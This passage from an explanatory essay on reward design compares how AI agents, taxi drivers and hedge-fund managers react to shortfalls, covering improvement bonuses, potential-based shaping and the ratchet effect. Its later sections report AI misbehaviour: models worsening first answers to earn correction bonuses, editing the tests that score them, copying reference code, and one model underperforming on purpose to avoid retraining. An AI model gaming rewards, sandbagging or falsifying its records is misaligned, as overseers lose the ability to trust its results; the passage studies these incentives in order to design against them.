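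$$\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17.$$

When the agent looks for examples of earning 1, it never sees the runs in which the gamble failed, because those runs had a different result. Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a run reached the goal reveals nothing about the luck in that run.

Being behind makes this worse because a shortfall can raise the request to an amount that only lucky runs achieved, as with the two conveyors in section 3. Here, a delivery agent that is asked for 16 would always choose the fast setting. If it then delivers 4, the program adds the missing 12 to the next request. That request may be larger than any recorded result, in which case the agent has no recorded run to follow and its behaviour depends on how the network extends the patterns it learned.

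To fix this, Paster and colleagues change what the user requests. Their method, ESPER, groups runs so that the groups carry no information about luck, then labels each run with its group's average result. The two settings would get labels of 10 and 7.6, so a lucky week of 16 would no longer look like an example of how to deliver 16. The table gives the best average scores in three games of chance, where the highest possible average is 1.

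| Game | Requesting a result | Requesting an average (ESPER) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The number puzzle 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

This is the right correction if the designer cares about averages. But if the customer needs exactly 20 units, an agent that requests averages would choose the usual speed and never reach 20, while one that copied the lucky runs would reach it 30% of the time. For such a customer, the designer should directly score the chance of reaching the target. The stock-based agents in section 3 can do this because they learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones.

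### Taxi drivers and daily income targets

Researchers have studied how people act when they are behind much more than how AI agents do. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a finding by the economist Alex Imas that reconciled conflicting results about losses. People took more risk after a loss if it had not yet been settled, but less risk once they had paid it. A level target resembles the first case because the shortfall still has to be made up. If AI agents responded as people do, closing the account at the end of each order might make them gamble less, but this is only an analogy.

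Taxi drivers can respond to a bad day by working longer. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock and colleagues found that drivers in two of their three samples worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. Among inexperienced drivers, a 10% higher hourly wage went with about 10% fewer hours, which is what would happen if they stopped work after earning a fixed amount.

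Such a target is a level target within the day and a rate target between days, since each morning starts from zero. It also reduces earnings. A driver who wants 200 dollars a day works 10 hours when the wage is 20 dollars an hour and 8 hours when it is 25, earning 400 dollars over the two days. Dividing the same 18 hours equally would bring in 405 dollars, and working 8 hours on the low-wage day and 10 on the high-wage day would bring in 410.

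Henry Farber disputed the finding in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), which found that a driver's decision to stop depended mainly on hours worked, not income earned. Measurement error is also a problem, because researchers calculate the hourly wage by dividing income by hours. Overstating the hours therefore understates the wage and makes long days look badly paid. Camerer and colleagues had tried to correct for this by using other drivers' wages on the same day.

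Farber's later paper, *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), covers every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, even when the opportunity was unexpected. New drivers who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed learned to respond more.

Neil Thakral and Linh Tô took a middle position in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021). They found that drivers were more likely to stop working after earning more, but recent earnings had a much stronger effect than money from earlier in the shift. Drivers seem to adjust their targets as the day goes on. This pattern resembles the fading balance in section 5 more than a fixed daily total, and helps explain why studies that looked only at the total disagreed.

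### Hedge funds below their high-water mark

Hedge-fund managers can respond to a shortfall by taking more risk with their investors' money. They often receive a share of the fund's profits, commonly 20%, but only on gains above the fund's previous highest value, called the *high-water mark*. After a loss, a manager doesn't earn this fee again until the fund passes that mark.

Suppose a fund has fallen from 100 million dollars to 80 million and the manager will leave in a year. A safe investment would raise it to 88 million and earn the manager no performance fee. A risky one would leave it at 112 million or 48 million with equal probability. The risky investment is worse for investors on average, but it gives the manager a 50% chance of a 2.4 million dollar fee.

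A manager who plans to stay has more to lose. At 88 million, the fund needs a further gain of about 14% before it pays a fee, but at 48 million it would have to more than double. *High-Water Marks: High Risk Appetites?* (2009), by Stavros Panageas and Mark Westerfield, models a manager with no fixed end date. This manager limits risk even if they care only about average pay, and puts the same share of the fund into risky assets however far the fund is below the mark. In the model, the one-sided fee encourages reckless investing only when there is also an end date.

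The evidence from actual funds is mixed. *Careers and Survival* (Brown, Goetzmann and Park, 2001) found that changes in a fund's risk depended on its performance relative to other funds, and not on its own gain or loss, which determines whether it is below its high-water mark. *Tournament Behavior in Hedge Funds* (Aragon and Nanda, 2012) found that funds tended to increase risk after performing poorly, but less so if they had a high-water mark or were in little immediate danger of closing. Cautious managers may simply be more likely to choose contracts with high-water marks. Still, the result fits Panageas and Westerfield's model and resembles Sakib and colleagues' finding that the threat of elimination mattered more than the size of the target.

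If the same reasoning holds for AI agents, a designer who gives an agent a level target should be careful about automatically replacing the agent when it misses a deadline. An agent that expects to continue, and whose objective covers the later weeks, would have to make up the larger shortfall left by a failed gamble. A hedge-fund manager can avoid this by closing the fund and opening another. The new fund's high-water mark starts at its opening value, so the manager can earn fees again without recovering the old investors' losses.

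## Whether an agent can gain by failing first

A hedge-fund manager who closes a fund escapes the consequences of a loss. Some objectives go further and pay an agent for having failed.

A level target doesn't reward an agent for failing first. Delivering 6 units one week and 14 the next scores the same as delivering 10 in both weeks, so the agent can make up for a bad week but can't gain from it.

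Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 point per unit and a bonus of $\alpha$ points for each unit by which the second week beats the first. If it delivers $x_1$ units and then $x_2$, its total is

$$x_1+x_2+\alpha(x_2-x_1)=(1-\alpha)x_1+(1+\alpha)x_2.$$

If $\alpha$ is above 1, each unit the agent delivers in the first week lowers its total score. With $\alpha=2$ and a limit of 10 units a week, an agent that delivers 10 units in both weeks scores 20 points, while one that delivers nothing in the first week and 10 units in the second scores 30.

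Partial compensation can also reward failure, though less directly. Under the half-decay rule in section 5, an agent that skips 4 units has to make up only 2 of them, so it saves the effort of delivering the other 2. Under a full level target, it would have to make up all 4.

### A bonus for correcting mistakes

Researchers have used an improvement bonus to teach language models to correct themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had a model answer a question, then asked it to fix any error and answer again. Ordinary training had produced models that gave the best first answer they could and then hardly changed it. To prevent this, their method, SCoRe, adds a bonus to the reward for the second attempt:

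$$\alpha(r_2-r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha=2$, a model that fails and then corrects itself earns $0+1+2=3$ points over both attempts, and a model that is right twice earns 2. Kumar and colleagues used $\alpha=10$, which makes the totals 11 and 2.

A model trained to maximise this total should get its first answer wrong on purpose. SCoRe avoids the problem by crediting each attempt only with its own immediate reward, so the first answer earns $r_1$ and no share of the bonus. By the second attempt, $r_1$ is fixed, so a right answer earns $1+\alpha$ points more than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect as weighting the second answer more heavily.

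Training also restrains the first answer in other ways. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the model's first answers close to the original model's. In the second stage, a correct first answer earns its own reward, and the penalty is weaker.

The protection depends on how the trainer assigns credit. If the first attempt also received later rewards, discounted by $\gamma$, its credit would be

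$$r_1+\gamma\bigl[r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)\bigr]=(1-\gamma\alpha)\,r_1+\gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2.$$

A model that could get the second answer right either way would then earn more reward by failing first whenever $\gamma\alpha$ was above 1. Kumar and colleagues tried $\gamma=0.8$ with $\alpha=1$, which puts $\gamma\alpha$ below 1, and the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. With their usual $\alpha$ of 10, any $\gamma$ above 0.1 would have rewarded failing first.

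The results show little sign that the agent learned to give worse first answers to earn the bonus. On a set of mathematics problems, training with the bonus raised first-attempt accuracy from 52.6% to 60.0%, the same level reached without it. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without it. On a programming test, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of only two problems.

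### Repairing the bonus

A designer who wants to score both attempts together can remove the incentive to fail by also rewarding the first attempt's gain over a fixed starting point $r_0$. The two bonuses add up to

$$\alpha(r_1-r_0)+\alpha(r_2-r_1)=\alpha(r_2-r_0).$$

The first answer's score cancels out of the bonus, so the agent no longer gains by lowering it. With $\alpha=2$ and $r_0=0$, failing and then correcting still earns 3 points, but answering correctly both times now earns 4.

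| Answers | No bonus | Bonus for second gain only | Bonus for both gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The agent must not be able to influence the starting point, $r_0$. If $r_0$ were its score on the previous task, the agent could do worse on that task to earn more on this one.

### Potential-based shaping

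The repair uses part of a general method from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Designers often add rewards for progress because an agent that earns nothing until the end of a task learns slowly, but these rewards can backfire. In the 1990s, for example, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles and earn the same reward on each loop.

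In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to the goal. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward of

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent therefore loses potential when it moves away and regains it when it returns. Over a task of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel except at the ends:

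$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the final potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. It is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, and the designer would need to know more about the task to rule this out.

The discount factor in $F$ must match the one in the agent's return. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this condition for potentials that can depend on the agent's history, which would include its accumulated shortfall. Suppose the potential is minus the number of units the agent is behind, and the designer uses $\gamma=0.9$ in $F$ but doesn't discount the return. The agent loses 3.6 points when it falls 4 units behind and gets 4 when it catches up, so it gains 0.4 points each time it fails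 and recovers. It also gets 0.4 points for every extra week it stays 4 units behind. If the return is also discounted by 0.9 per week, the 4 points for catching up a week later count as only 3.6, so the gain disappears.

The opposite mismatch also changes the objective. Nasrin (2026) notes in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* that simple step-by-step improvements cancel exactly in an undiscounted return but not in a discounted one. In the same example, the agent would lose 4 points by falling behind and earn 3.6 by catching up a week later, so failing first would leave it worse off.

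The final potential must also be zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length, and adds that the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), however, warns that the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy. The extra rewards cancel only if the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving, and a careless update to the potential can make those amounts differ.

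Potential-based shaping can't turn a rate target into a level target. If the potential is minus the accumulated shortfall, an agent that ends 4 units behind loses 4 points along the way but regains them when the potential returns to zero at the end. To make the agent compensate, the designer has to leave the final potential in place, as the stock-based reward in section 3 does. The total then depends on the final shortfall, but the agent still can't gain by making the shortfall larger along the way.

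*Tev* (2026), which describes training for long computer tasks, also keeps the final potential on purpose. Its progress rewards score a nearly finished task higher than one the agent hardly started, but any run that passes the final check still outscores any run that fails. The repaired self-correction bonus also changes the objective, by giving more weight to the final answer.

Bonuses for reaching milestones have no such guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that giving a bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly but can still change which runs the agent prefers. A bonus at every step can also encourage the agent to delay finishing. A bonus for each recovery would be especially risky for an agent that makes up shortfalls, because the agent could fall behind again to earn another.

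### Have models learned to fail first?

In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that when they rewarded a model only for the difference $r_2-r_1$, training often increased the difference by making the first answer worse.

Their own method rewards $r_2-0.5r_1$ and applies that reward to both answers. Failing and then correcting earns 1 point, while being right twice earns 0.5, so the model can still gain by failing first. Even so, one model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 9.0% to 45.0%, close to the 46.4% it reached when the researchers trained only the second answer. A likely reason is that the same network writes both answers. Before training, when the model's second answer was wrong, it had barely changed its first answer in 93% of cases. Training that improved the second answer could therefore also improve the first.

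In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to decide when to change an answer. The model answers a question, argues against its answer, rules on whether the opposing answer is correct, and then gives a final answer. It earns 1 point for a correct first answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling. A correct final answer usually earns 1 point, but it earns 2 if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong, because the model then has to find the correct answer itself. The model loses points for giving up a correct answer or rejecting a valid correction.

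If the ruling and the final answer are right, the totals are:

| | Opposing answer wrong | Opposing answer right |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| First answer wrong | 2.4 | 1.4 |

A model that always recovered would therefore lose 1 point by failing first when the opposing answer was right, and nothing when it was wrong. During training, the opposing answer was right 38% of the time after a wrong first answer, so failing first would earn 2.02 points on average instead of 2.4.

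Abbasloo and Cheng write that they had seen the exploit in their own code, with a model making its first answer worse so that it had something to correct. They don't describe the incident in detail, but they report several checks on the final method. Average first-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks didn't fall:

| Model | Before training | Trained on first answers only | Trained with self-disagreement |
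|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 54.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 27.0% | 37.0% | 36.9% |

The comparison with ordinary accuracy training matters because a model could improve on its starting point and still be holding back. But average accuracy can hide a few questions on which the model fails deliberately. The researchers treat first-answer accuracy as a safeguard rather than a result, since it rose under every training method.

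They also checked whether the model was copying the opposing answer. It did so in about 40% of cases when training rewarded correct rulings, compared with 69% when only the first answer earned a reward. Fewer than 2% of its answers were unreadable, so it wasn't exploiting the answer format either. None of these checks would catch a model that refused valid corrections, so the reward includes a separate penalty for that.

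One of their comparison runs provides more direct evidence about the incentive. It gave only 0.5 points for a right first answer and added 0.3 for a correction the model found by itself. When the opposing answer was wrong, the model could earn 2.7 points by failing first, compared with 1.9 by being right throughout. First-answer accuracy was 70.6%, against 71.0% under the main reward, a difference of one question in 327. The incentive had no visible effect in this single run, which the researchers measured after 150 training steps. To exploit it, a model has to withhold an answer it could have given and produce it later, and it may need more training to learn that strategy.

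A sharper test would be to tell the model which questions carry a correction bonus, then compare its first answers on those questions with those on similar questions without the bonus. If it did worse on the questions with the bonus, the bonus would be the likely cause.

### Changing the record instead of the result

An agent that can change the record may not need to fail first. With the bonus of 2 points per unit of improvement, an agent that delivered 10 units last week could report 6 and earn 8 extra points this week. An agent with a level target has the opposite incentive, which is to hide a real shortfall. In section 4's example, making up 4 missing units lowers the agent's score by 16 points, and it could avoid that loss by erasing the shortfall from the record.

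Old entries stop mattering to an agent with a rate target once it has received its score, but they matter to an agent with a level target until it has made up the shortfall. An agent that needs reward signals after deployment also depends, for as long as it runs, on measurements it might be able to alter.

Models do tamper with measurements when they can. In an experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models learning to program could edit the tests that scored their work. Nobody told them to, but many tried from the first training step. Their programs usually failed even the rewritten tests, and the models switched to solving the problems honestly. When that earned too little reward, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time more effectively.

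Difficult targets can strengthen such behaviour. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write fast code for graphics chips. A small model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. When it couldn't write a correct program of its own, the copies were probably the only attempts that earned a reward, so training reinforced them. The researchers switched to a more capable model and gave no reward to programs that used forbidden shortcuts.

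Neither experiment involved a record of past shortfalls, so applying the results to an agent with a level target is an inference. The results still suggest that the agent shouldn't be able to edit its own record, particularly when it is too far behind to catch up honestly. The customer could count the units on arrival, and a separate program could keep the total.

An agent can also misreport what it expects to achieve. If it earns a bonus for beating its own forecast, it should forecast as little as possible. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a remedy in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976). Suppose the agent earns 2 points for each unit it forecasts and 1 for each unit above the forecast, and loses 3 for each unit below it. If it can deliver exactly 10 units, its options are:

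| Forecast | Delivery | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 14 | 10 | 28 − 12 = 16 |

The agent does best by forecasting honestly because each forecast unit earns more than a unit delivered beyond the forecast, but less than the penalty for failing to deliver a forecast unit. If deliveries are uncertain, the agent's best forecast with these numbers is its median delivery, the amount it is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The scheme works only if the overseer doesn't use a high forecast to demand more later.

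### The ratchet effect

Workers have a reason to hold back when good results raise their later targets. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. The sociologist Donald Roy observed it while working in a machine shop and described it in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). Machinists limited their output on well-paid jobs because they expected the company to cut the rate per piece if they earned too much.

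Weitzman modelled the effect in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In a simple version, an agent earns 1 point for each unit above its target $q_t$, and the overseer then moves the target part of the way towards the latest result:

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\lambda(x_t-q_t).$$

An extra unit this week earns 1 point now but raises next week's target by $\lambda$, the following week's by $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and so on. For an agent with no end date that discounts each week by $\gamma$, the extra unit is really worth

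$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\lambda}$$

points. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=\tfrac12$, that is about 0.18. If an extra unit costs the agent more effort than that, it should hold back. An agent that gives more weight to the future should hold back even more, because it cares more about the higher targets.

When $\lambda=1$, each week's target is last week's result, so the agent earns an improvement bonus every week. The ratchet effect and the exploit in SCoRe's total therefore both arise because the agent's own results set the standard for its later ones.

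With a level target, by contrast, an extra unit this week reduces what the agent has to deliver later. The ratchet appears only if an overseer also raises the weekly target $x^*$ after good results.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval found that workers held back substantially when there was no competition, but that the effect nearly disappeared when either firms or workers had to compete. An overseer could similarly set an AI agent's target from other agents' results, but copies of one model might all hold back in the same way.

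There is some evidence that language models will do worse on a task to avoid the consequences of doing well. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Alexander Meinke, Bronson Schoen and colleagues gave models an arithmetic test along with documents about what would happen afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when they said that a score above 50% would lead to retraining that removed its arithmetic skills. The experiment didn't involve rising targets, and the model is now old, but an agent that expected a good week to bring a harder quota would face a similar choice.

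The overseer could remove the incentive by fixing every weekly target in advance for as long as the agent's objective applies. But after a good month, the overseer would want to raise the remaining targets, and an agent that foresaw this would hold back from the start. Like the central bank in section 7, the overseer would need a way to commit itself to the original targets.
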